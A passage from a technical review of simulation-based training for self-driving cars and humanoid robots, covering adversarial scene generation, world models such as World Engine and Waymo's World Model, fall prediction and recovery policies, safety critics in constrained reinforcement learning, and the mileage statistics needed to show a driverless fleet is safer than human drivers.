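SHRED shows that self-play can produce fairly realistic traffic without demonstrations, but its training still relies on human knowledge. The team used 80,000 recorded scenes to set limits for comfortable acceleration, and engineers wrote preferences such as keeping to crossings into the rewards. The team acknowledges that right-of-way conventions missing from the rewards may not emerge. At the parked lorry, someone would have to penalise the blocked car for going first, or show the policy how people handle the situation.

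In one of SPACeR's test scenes, the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated one drove straight on without leaving the road. Both choices were reasonable, but the simulated car got a low realism score for its use of the road. A high realism score doesn't prove that a policy is safe around people, either. In the spiced self-play tests, SMART had the highest realism score but caused at least twice as many collisions in recorded traffic as the spiced policies with 30 minutes of data or more.

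### What live drivers would add

None of these tests included a live driver. People in driving simulators could share the simulated road with the policy, and a collision would hurt nobody. At the parked lorry, a recorded driver goes or waits regardless of what the policy does, but a live one may hesitate, creep forward or wave the other car through. Researchers could then count the standoffs and the times people had to brake hard to prevent a crash the policy would have caused. They could also repeat the encounters over several days to see whether people learn to take advantage of a cautious car.

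Such a test does not need to be large. If the true at-fault rates were 2.1% and 0.7%, as in recorded traffic, about 1,100 encounters per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At nine seconds each, these encounters would take less than three hours of driving per policy, plus the time to set up each scene. People may take more risks in a simulator than on the road, so a good result would still need confirmation with real cars, starting on a closed track.

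## Can a simulator supply the rare hazards of the road?

Most encounters on the road are ordinary, and a policy can practise them in recorded traffic or by self-play, but the dangerous ones are rare. If a car meets an event once in ten million kilometres, a person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in 670 years. Waymo's cars, at two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week, would meet it about 17 times a year, and each time would be a little different.

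A policy learns almost nothing about such an event from ordinary driving. At 30 km/h, ten million kilometres take 1.2 billion seconds, so a five-second event is one 240-millionth of the recording. A network trained to match human driving on average could get those five seconds completely wrong with no visible effect on its score. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Gigaflow discarded about 80% of transitions because their advantages were so close to zero.

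Recordings also contain few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that recorded near misses almost always end safely because the people in the recording cars resolve most conflicts in time. According to *SAFER* (2026), demonstrations without mistakes also lack examples of how to correct them. Developers can't deliberately cause crashes on public roads to collect data, so they try to create them in simulation.

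### From altered recordings to generated scenes

Engineers can start from a recorded near miss and change one thing, for example by making a cyclist set off half a second earlier. The road, the vehicles and their starting positions are real, but the cyclist's new movement and everyone's response to it are invented.

An adversarial search automates the choice of what to change by trying out paths for another road user and keeping those that bring it into conflict with the car. The Wisconsin team used STRIVE, a search method from 2022, on 158 recorded scenes. For each conflict, STRIVE also produces a path the car could have taken to escape, which helps to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid. The search shows what could go wrong but not how often it does, and that frequency also matters for safety testing. A policy trained only among drivers who swerve at it may also become overly cautious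 in normal traffic.

A policy that drives from camera images also needs pictures of the altered scene. A common way to make them is Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from places where the camera never was. The layout and appearance of the street are real, but the program can only estimate surfaces the camera didn't see. The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

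In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a camera-based policy in such scenes, which they say had not been done before. They picked 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of expert driving, rebuilt each as a separate scene and kept 337 for testing. They first trained the policy by imitation, then trained it in the scenes with PPO, adding one imitation step for every four reinforcement learning steps. They penalised it for hitting anything and for straying too far from the human driver's path or heading.

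In the test scenes, the finished policy had a collision ratio of 0.089, or about 30 in 337. The best of three earlier imitation systems had 0.270. The same network trained further by imitation alone is a fairer comparison. It had 0.229, so practice removed about three-fifths of the collisions. But the other cars only replay their recorded paths, so the policy can't learn how people respond to it. An episode also ends if the car strays far from the human's path, because the images then become noisy, so the policy can't learn emergency swerves that go that far.

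A world model trained on video generates future camera images from the car's planned movement and either a starting image or a written description, so it doesn't need a reconstructed street. At most the starting scene is real, and the model generates everything after it from patterns in the training videos.

### World Engine step by step

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines altered recordings, guided search and reconstruction. The team includes researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei.

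One method starts with a policy trained by imitation. A simple simulator replays each recorded scene as moving boxes while the policy drives one of the cars, and flags every scene in which that car hits something or leaves the road. The policy had trained on half of a set of 103,288 scenes from nuPlan, and the simulator flagged 5,340 scenes in that half, or about one in ten. These are scenes where this particular policy fails, and many may be quite common on real roads.

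The program then rebuilds the flagged scenes with Gaussian splatting, typically from 11 seconds of camera and laser data. It models moving objects separately from the background, so it can move, remove or reroute a car and render the resulting images.

A second network, called the behaviour world model, creates new traffic for each scene. It starts with random paths for all road users and removes the randomness in small steps until the paths resemble recorded traffic. Engineers can specify where a car should end up, such as just in front of the policy's car, or steer each step towards closer encounters. The model can produce hundreds of variants of one recorded scene.

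In the last step, the policy trains further by reinforcement learning. It maximises

expected return − λ × Σ D_KL(π(·|o) ‖ π_ref(·|o))

where π_ref is the original policy, the sum runs over the steps of a drive and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SPACeR used the same kind of penalty to keep self-play close to human driving. Here it keeps the policy from forgetting how to drive normally. Training also mixes in real recordings and concentrates on moments of failure or near failure. On nuPlan this step took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for the original training.

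The team tested several versions on 288 hard four-second scenes that were not in the training set. A run succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road. The overall score also accounts for progress and safety margins.

| Further training on | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
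| Recordings of hard scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of hard scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive practice in hard scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Interactive practice with new traffic (full World Engine) | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut the failures from about 76 to 32. Reinforcement learning on real recordings, even of hard scenes, did not raise the success rate, and further imitation of the hard recordings raised it only to 74.5%. Training on synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method did, but the resulting policy made much less progress, so it apparently avoided many crashes by driving more cautiously.

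Li and colleagues estimate that matching this gain with recordings alone would take 10 to 14 times as much data. This is a large extrapolation, since the largest dataset they tried was twice the size of the original policy's training set. The tests also ran in World Engine's own simulator, so some of the gain may come from the policy adapting to that simulator's images and traffic.

### From Huawei's simulator to Shanghai

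The team repeated the procedure on a much stronger policy for Huawei's driving system, trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. At an average of 30 km/h, those recordings would cover 2.4 million kilometres and have only about a one in five chance of including an event that occurs once every ten million kilometres. For further training, the team mixed a million generated clips with five million ordinary ones, then tested the resulting policy in Huawei's own simulator on the computer used in the cars.

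| Test scenes | Number of scenes | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with the car cutting in | −45.5% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

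The project's web page, *World Engine*, presents the 45.5% as a reduction in the overall collision rate, but it applies only to cut-ins. Its reliability also depends on how many collisions were counted, since a drop from 11 to 6 would give the same percentage. The improvement in common driving is reassuring, because training on emergencies could easily have made the policy worse at everything else.

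They also drove a Huawei AITO M9 for about 200 kilometres on public roads in Shanghai, twice by day on one route and once at night on another. The new policy needed no interventions and the original needed one, when it failed to respond to a car cutting in. The test is far too short to show an improvement. If both policies needed an intervention once every 200 kilometres on average, either would still have a 37% chance of completing the distance without one.

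Li and colleagues acknowledge that World Engine can't discover a type of event that no car has recorded, and that its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are not realistic enough. Their co-author Kashyap Chitta (kashyap7x) adds in *World Modeling for Physical AI* that the simulation took millions of GPU hours and that the reconstructions typically extend only a few metres around the car. Runs are therefore short, and reinforcement learning makes only small changes to the policy. Chitta expects generative world models to overcome some of these limits and notes that NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo have each recently presented one.

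### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, Waymo can simulate things its own cars have never recorded. Further training taught the model to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images, in the form that Waymo's sensors would deliver.

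Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change the car's driving, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way on the real drive. They can change the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. And they can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

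These examples show that the model can generate convincing scenes and follow instructions, but not that practising in those scenes improves driving. Waymo gave no figures for a policy's performance before and after such training, or for the faults that generated scenes had exposed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes training the company's driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, including scenes with potential collisions, so generated hazards could well be part of that training. The simulated flood did not prevent the recall over flooded roads three months later, though Waymo may not have used such scenes to train the cars involved.

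How accurate a generated hazard has to be depends on the decision it is meant to teach. A car should stop for an elephant even if the simulated one walks oddly. Whether it should drive through water depends on the depth, which a realistic picture of a flood doesn't specify. Engineers would have to set the depth and make the reward depend on it.

Other companies provide some evidence that training in a world model works, though not for hazards this rare. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy inside one to imitate human decisions, then used it in comma.ai's driver-assistance system on real roads. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a generative model. The training reduced collisions and let the car complete more scenarios, but only in simulated tests.

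### Crashes that the model leaves out

Ordinary driving footage contains thousands of near misses but hardly any crashes. The Wisconsin team tested how this affects the predictions of world models trained on it. They took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents and gave two models, Vista and GEM, a single image from shortly before each crash, along with the path the car took. An accurate model should show a collision in every case.

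From half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. When they failed to generate one, it was most often because the simulated car left the path it had been given, for example by stopping. In other cases the two vehicles moved at the same speed so the gap never closed, the scene froze, or the other vehicle changed course or vanished. These videos can look realistic while making a dangerous action appear safe.

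The team then trained its own model on about 6,200 clips of crashes as well as ordinary driving. The model showed the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also generated a crash in 8% of the calm dashcam clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. That rate is high for training, because a policy punished for imaginary crashes may learn to brake when there is no danger. The accident clips for training and testing came from the same collection, so the model may do worse on other footage.

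In a further test, a van with a human driver approached a dummy pedestrian on a cart. The researchers later used each model to generate and score two futures, one where the van braked and one where it drove on. Once the dummy had started to cross, their model favoured braking in all 30 decisions, while Vista did so in only nine. Before the crossing, their model wrongly favoured braking in three of 30 decisions. Accident footage therefore helped the model recognise a hazard in a new setting. But the model takes 23 seconds to generate one short video, so it can't yet make such decisions on the road.

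### Skids and grip

A correct prediction that two vehicles will collide doesn't show that the simulated car moves as a real one would. The Wisconsin model receives the car's path as an input, so something else has to determine whether the tyres could follow that path. If the input is a sharp turn on an icy road, the model may produce a convincing video of a turn that no real car could make.

In RAD, a formula moves the car. The heading changes at a rate of

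v ÷ L × tan(δ)

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. The formula has no term for grip. A car with axles 2.8 metres apart, steering 5 degrees at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), would experience a sideways acceleration of

20² ÷ 2.8 × tan(5°) ≈ 12.5 metres per second squared.

Ordinary tyres can accelerate a car at perhaps 8 or 9 m/s² on a dry road and about 1 m/s² on ice. A formula that ignores this difference does little harm in slow, dense traffic, but a policy that practised with it in snowy scenes would learn that snow changes the view and has no effect on steering. Better video alone won't solve this problem, but engineers can combine the images with a proper tyre model, as conventional vehicle simulators do.

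### Traffic that gets cause and effect wrong

A simulator also has to keep the hazard in place when the policy does something new. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested this with 186 cases in CARLA, where they could run the same world again with a different action. In one case, a car comes out of a side street just after the world model takes over. The researchers asked the model to show what would have happened if the policy's car had accelerated, in which case the other car should still appear.

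The researchers scored each video from 0, if it resembled a run without the event, to 1, if it matched the true rerun. By one measure of similarity, Vista averaged 0.38 and another model, DrivingWorld, 0.31. Both tended to produce smooth videos in which the crucial vehicle was missing or in the wrong place, because they had received only images from before it appeared. When the researchers transferred the later images into the new camera view and let the models fill the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. A world model therefore needs the recording of a near miss to generate variations of it. The test covered only one second, in which the other vehicles followed fixed paths.

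Over longer periods, the other vehicles have to react. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic models that normally control every car in a scene, but made one car follow its recorded path. In one scene, that car stops as the light turns yellow and the simulated car behind drives into it, so a policy trained there would be penalised for stopping at traffic lights.

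When a simulation model no longer controlled one of the cars, realism fell clearly in 17% of scenes for TrafficBots, 36% for GUMP and under 1% for SMART. GUMP had scored higher than TrafficBots on the standard realism test, so a higher score on that test doesn't mean a better training environment. Training TrafficBots with a random tenth of the road users following their recorded movements cut its share to 7%, with almost no loss of realism.

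### Policies that exploit the errors

Such errors can lead reinforcement learning to prefer a dangerous action. Suppose that pulling out into a gap saves time worth 0.5, with a one in ten chance of a crash that costs 10. Waiting earns 0. The true average reward for pulling out is

0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.5

so the car should wait. If the world model shows only 12% of the crashes, as GEM did half a second before impact, the average becomes

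0.5 − 0.12 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.38

and training will favour pulling out. With a model that shows 86% of them, the average is −0.36 and the policy learns to wait.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal, where one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. It proves that with a large enough set of possible policies, some reversal is essentially unavoidable. It also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on the length of simulated runs within which training can avoid a milder form of the problem. That fits the results on TRON 1, where longer runs in the learned model ruined the policy.

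A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, lists exploitation as a known problem of training driving policies in learned models. The most direct demonstration is still Singh's audit of learned models for a walking robot. For driving, the evidence so far is mainly of simulator faults, such as missing crashes and cars that don't brake, rather than of policies that learned to exploit those faults and then failed on the road.

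One remedy is to trust the simulation less where it is probably wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026), which deals with general-purpose robots, uses a separate network to estimate how unreliable each short piece of generated video is, and adjusts the reward accordingly during training. The network learns by comparing generated videos with recordings of what really happened after the same actions. A developer could collect enough recordings of cars cutting in to train such a network, but nobody has a recording of a self-driving car encountering a tornado.

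## Can simulated falls make real robots safer?

Traffic recordings contain hardly any crashes, but a physics simulator can produce as many falls as researchers want. In the work described so far, simulated falls were mostly a by-product of learning to walk. Several teams now cause them on purpose to teach robots to notice when they are about to fall, land with less damage and get up again. Others use simulation to prepare a safeguard that intervenes while a real robot is learning.

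### Seeing a fall coming

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes of real falls in hardware experiments with humanoids, then worked out how to reproduce each one in simulation.

| Cause | How the team simulated it |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 2 to 10 times as much noise as in the walking policy's training |
| Outside force | A sudden change in body speed of up to 2 m/s |
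| Slipping foot | A sideways or forward jolt of 1 m/s to the supporting foot |
| Tripping | Unfamiliar ground and obstacles up to 15 centimetres high |
| Delay | Up to 0.2 seconds between observation and action |
| Wrong physics | Joint stiffness and damping at 0.2 to 3 times the normal values, and a centre of mass 10 centimetres off |

Each simulated walk combined one to three causes, based on how often the team had seen them occur together. The resulting 81,920 trajectories include the robot's attempts to regain its balance and the falls that followed.

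The team used 65,536 of these to train a fall predictor, a small network that reads the body's tilt and rotation and the joint angles and speeds 50 times a second. Labelling the data was difficult because nobody can name the exact moment a stumble becomes a fall. The team labelled the first two thirds of each trajectory as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and left the part in between out of training.

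| States labelled as falling | Middle part | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last third of the trajectory | None | 4.1% | 1.22 seconds |
| Last 0.2 seconds | Labelled safe | 0.35% | 0.18 seconds |
| Last 0.1 seconds | Left out | 0.04% | 0.29 seconds |
| Last 0.2 seconds | Left out | 0.06% | 0.41 seconds |
| Last 0.4 seconds | Left out | 0.16% | 0.70 seconds |

The false-alarm rate is the share of stable states that the predictor mistakes for a fall. A rate of 0.06% sounds negligible, but a robot that checks 50 times a second would get

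50 × 3,600 × 0.0006 = 108 wrong readings an hour.

The rate in ordinary walking is probably much lower, since the simulated walks were full of shoves and slips. On a real Unitree G1, gentle pushes never set off a false alarm, though Meng and colleagues don't say how many pushes they tried. They also give no rate for missed falls.

### Landing with less damage

Once the predictor detects a fall, a second policy takes over from the walking controller. The second policy trained in episodes of 40 steps (0.8 seconds), because the impact is brief and a longer episode would dilute the training signal from it. The reward penalises overloaded joints and contact forces, with contact weighted at 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Training took 280 GPU hours.

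The team then compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints give way slowly (damping) | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The reductions given in the abstract, 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in torque, come from simulation, although the abstract reads as if they came from the real G1. They are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which needs no learning, the reductions are 59% and 57%.

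On the real G1, the team measured impulse, which is the force added up over 100 milliseconds of the fall. It dropped by 22.1%, from 367.1 newton seconds with damping to 286.1. In simulation, impulse dropped by a similar 18%, although the team measured it over a single time step. Impulse is expected to drop less than peak force, because the ground has to stop the robot either way and a good landing mainly spreads the stop over a longer time. The robot braced itself with its elbows and turned its hands upwards, including after a rope tripped it at 3 metres per second.

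Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a G1 to land on its arms, bent into a triangle to spread the load over several joints. When an earlier version directly rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, it learned to ram them straight into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. Simulated arms survive any impact, so a landing policy protects only the parts whose damage the engineers included in the reward.

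The 81,920 simulated falls damaged no hardware, but the team knew which falls to simulate because real robots had fallen first. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, so falls from stairs and ledges, which Meng and colleagues note often cause the worst damage, remain a problem. When they tried the system with a walking controller that had a very different gait, the landing policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping, but they had to retrain the predictor. A robot that is still learning keeps changing its gait, so its predictor could quickly become outdated.

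### Getting up again

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials, and 25 of those falls required human help. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, cite these numbers as a reason to teach humanoids to stand up on their own. Hwangbo and colleagues had taught the four-legged ANYmal to do this in 2019, but a humanoid needs a longer sequence of contacts and may have to lower its torso before raising it.

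He and colleagues split the problem in two. A first policy learns to get up with few limits on speed or smoothness, and finds a violent motion that takes less than a second. A second policy learns to follow that motion at one-eighth speed, under strict limits. It trains on varied ground and from thousands of different lying poses, which the team got by dropping simulated robots from half a metre. A separate policy rolls the robot onto its back if it is lying face down.

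The policies were tested on a real G1 on six surfaces, including brick, muddy grass and snow. The robot got up from its back in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% using the manufacturer's controller. It rolled over in 98.3% of trials. These percentages would fit 47, 25 and 59 successes in 60 trials.

Getting up took about six seconds. At that speed, recovering from the 440 falls of a STRIDE run would take 44 minutes, compared with more than three and a half hours if people took 30 seconds each time. But with a success rate of 78.3%, someone would still have to help about 95 times. A robot that can get up can also keep practising. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) describes four-legged robots that recovered from falls automatically while training on real grass, carpet and mattresses. Before this training, their sideways gaits ended in falls on every surface. Afterwards, those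 gaits were reliable.

Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the real robot. One policy that He and colleagues trained with simplified body shapes got up about 94% of the time in simulation with the full shapes, almost as often as their final policy, but it failed all five trials on a real flat floor. The team blames contacts that differed from those in its training.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*. They used five human demonstrations and simulated practice to train a single policy to keep the robot balanced, soften the fall if that fails, and then stand it back up. On a real G1, the policy got the robot up in 10 of 10 trials on a mat and 8 of 10 on slippery plastic, compared with 10 and 7 for the manufacturer's controller. HoST, another learned policy, succeeded in one trial on the mat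 and none on the plastic, though it had succeeded 99.4% of the time on flat ground in simulation. Xu and colleagues ran HoST themselves, so their setup may explain part of its failure.

None of these policies used vision. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a privileged teacher policy learned from nine human demonstrations on flat ground and from simulated terrain whose shape it was given. The student policy uses a depth camera on the robot's head, so the robot can reach for a step before hitting it. On varied simulated terrain, the robot stood up from lying down in 90.8% of trials and recovered from a fall in progress in 91.3%. With a version of the policy that had no camera, the rates were 74.3% and 80.6%.

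The policy from Xu and colleagues stood up only 35.3% of the time on the same terrain, compared with 93.2% on uneven ground in their own tests. These success rates clearly depend heavily on the terrain.

The researchers then pushed a real G1 off a platform and towards stairs, switching the policy on only once the robot had tilted 20 degrees. The version with the camera recovered more often without dangerous contact to its upper body, especially after diagonal pushes towards the stairs. The blind version sometimes got to its feet after such a contact, so counting only whether the robot stood up would have hidden the difference. Each setting had five trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

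The largest count of real falls comes from *ReLoco* (2026), in which one policy both walks and gets up. The researchers kicked a Tiangong 3.0 humanoid 47 times. It stayed up five times and got up from all 34 falls in which the policy kept running. In the other eight attempts, the robot's hardware protection activated. If those count as failures, the robot recovered from 34 of 42, or 81%.

### Limiting falls during learning

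A robot that learns on real hardware also has to survive its own experiments. An ordinary reward puts a price on falling, and a policy will pay that price if it gains enough elsewhere. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit instead:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected return, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, J_C without discounting is the probability of falling in an episode.

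Suppose a careful gait earns 6 and falls in 1% of episodes, while a fast one earns 10 and falls in 8%. With a penalty of 20 per fall, the fast gait wins:

careful: 6 − 0.01 × 20 = 5.8
fast: 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 8.4

The careful gait scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 57, a threshold an engineer can't know in advance. With d set to 0.05, the limit rules out the fast gait however high its reward.

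On a real robot, the limit has to hold throughout training. An untrained policy can't stay within it, so many methods add a safety critic and a recovery policy. The safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to a fall, and the recovery policy takes over if that estimate is too high.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of a fall. The robot stumbles, and the learning policy selects a long step with an estimated 30% chance of a fall. Because that is above the threshold, the robot instead takes the recovery policy's short step, which has an estimated 4% chance. If the estimates are right, 100 such stumbles lead to about 4 falls instead of 30.

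*Recovery RL* (2020) uses this arrangement and trains the critic on stored data before the task begins. Its physical test was obstacle avoidance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, but replaced the critic with fixed limits. The recovery controller takes over if the body tilts by more than 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than half a metre per second, or has a height outside the range of 20 to 30 centimetres. The team tuned this controller in simulation. It has few settings, and it worked better on the robot than a neural network they had trained for the same job.

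| Task | Practice on the robot | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps in a row instead of two |

Yang and colleagues have no matching fall counts for learning without protection, because the unprotected methods couldn't complete the ten runs needed for a single policy update without falling. However, their task was easier than learning to walk from scratch, because their policies only adjusted the rhythm and foot placement of a controller that could already walk, and the balancing policy had trained in simulation first.

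The safeguard also needs training. In *SafeExplorer*, a simulation study, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave the learner a ready-made recovery policy. With it, the learner fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than PPO on three simulated robots, the last of them a Unitree Go1. These ratios leave out any falls during the recovery policy's own training. Those falls do no damage if that training takes place in a simulator.

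### When the safety critic is wrong

A critic trained on simulated failures can overestimate or underestimate the risk of a fall. When Yang and colleagues tested a Recovery RL critic on the real A1, the robot didn't fall, but the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the first steps, compared with 6.8% under the fixed limits. The critic had been trained on data from a policy that tried to fall, so it predicted the worst outcome for every action. This left the learner little chance to practise. In simulation, the same kind of critic triggered the recovery policy more often than the fixed limits did and still allowed more falls, an average of 603 compared with 335.

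Underestimating the risk is more dangerous. Suppose the floor is oily and the long step now has a 30% chance of causing a fall, but a critic trained only on dry floors estimates 5%. That is below the threshold, so the robot takes the step. Yang and colleagues point out that neural safety critics offer no guarantee in states absent from their training data.

One remedy is to train several critics from different random starting weights. Their risk estimates tend to be similar for familiar states but diverge for unfamiliar ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines these estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones. If five critics estimate the risk of the long step at 2, 4, 5, 20 and 44%, the two highest average 32%, which is enough to block it.

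The critics trained in simulation on flat ground, learning to predict whether a four-legged robot would fall within a set time. On uneven ground with stronger pushes, their predictions diverged more and their combined safety estimate dropped before falls. The robot completed more episodes than with PPO alone. Predicting half a second ahead worked best, while critics that predicted a full second ahead became too cautious. The team also stored past failures separately and kept replaying them, because a policy that rarely falls produces too few new examples to keep the critics accurate.

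Disagreement can't reveal every danger, though, because all five critics learn from the same simulator. If the sensor readings on oil look normal until the foot slips, the critics may all give the same wrong answer. In Ju and colleagues' method, disagreement also makes the correction to the action smaller, so the critics have less effect when they are uncertain.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead have the robot fall back on a cautious policy, trained for example in simulation. The robot switches to it when

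cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for uncertainty ≥ d

If the robot has used 0.03 of a 0.10 limit and the model predicts it will use another 0.05, the total is 0.08 and the robot may continue. Adding an uncertainty penalty of 0.04 raises the total to 0.12, so the cautious policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that this method keeps every training episode within the limit with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real machine and that the model's uncertainty estimate covers its true error. An unexpected floor surface could make both assumptions false.

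Real data can expose such errors, and Ju and colleagues suggest training their critics further on it. Yang and colleagues had already tuned their safeguard on the real A1 by running a policy that acted at random and adjusting the limits until the recovery controller took over early enough to prevent falls.

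## How many real kilometres does it take to show that a car is safe?

Researchers can count a walking robot's falls in an afternoon, but fatal car crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without showing whether it has them less often than human drivers do. The distance needed depends on how common the outcome being measured is and how large an improvement the company wants to prove.

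### Driving without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a car's fatal crash rate is about 3/n per mile, it has a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash. A higher rate would make that record less likely, so for a car that has achieved it, 3/n is the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate.

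Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles:

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles, or 443 million kilometres.

NHTSA put the 2024 rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the distance to 250 million miles. In 2016, either distance looked impractical. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far, although 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

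Even a very safe car can fail this test. A car that caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would still have about a 45% chance of causing at least one death in 275 million miles.

After a death, the company has to compare two rates, and a small difference between them takes far longer to detect. Suppose self-driving cars really cause 20% fewer deaths. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, and the self-driving cars about 96. Chance typically moves a count of 96 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so the gap of 24 is only about two and a half times the random variation. Researchers need roughly that much for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In general,

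miles needed ≈ 6.2 × r_car ÷ (r_human − r_car)²

where r_car and r_human are the two rates per mile. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they need much less driving. The human injury rates below come from Waymo's comparison and count vehicles involved in crashes, while the death rate counts people.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
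|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 590 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 33 million |

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers a stricter target of one fatal error per billion hours, which would make a car a thousand times safer than a human driver. It estimates that proving that a car meets it would take 30 billion miles. At 30 mph, that distance takes a billion hours, so the 3/n rule would require three times as much, or 90 billion miles.

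### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
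|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rates as exact. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

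The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 instead of an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes showed a smaller reduction, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit its car from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that file federal reports, without using mileage, and also points to fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

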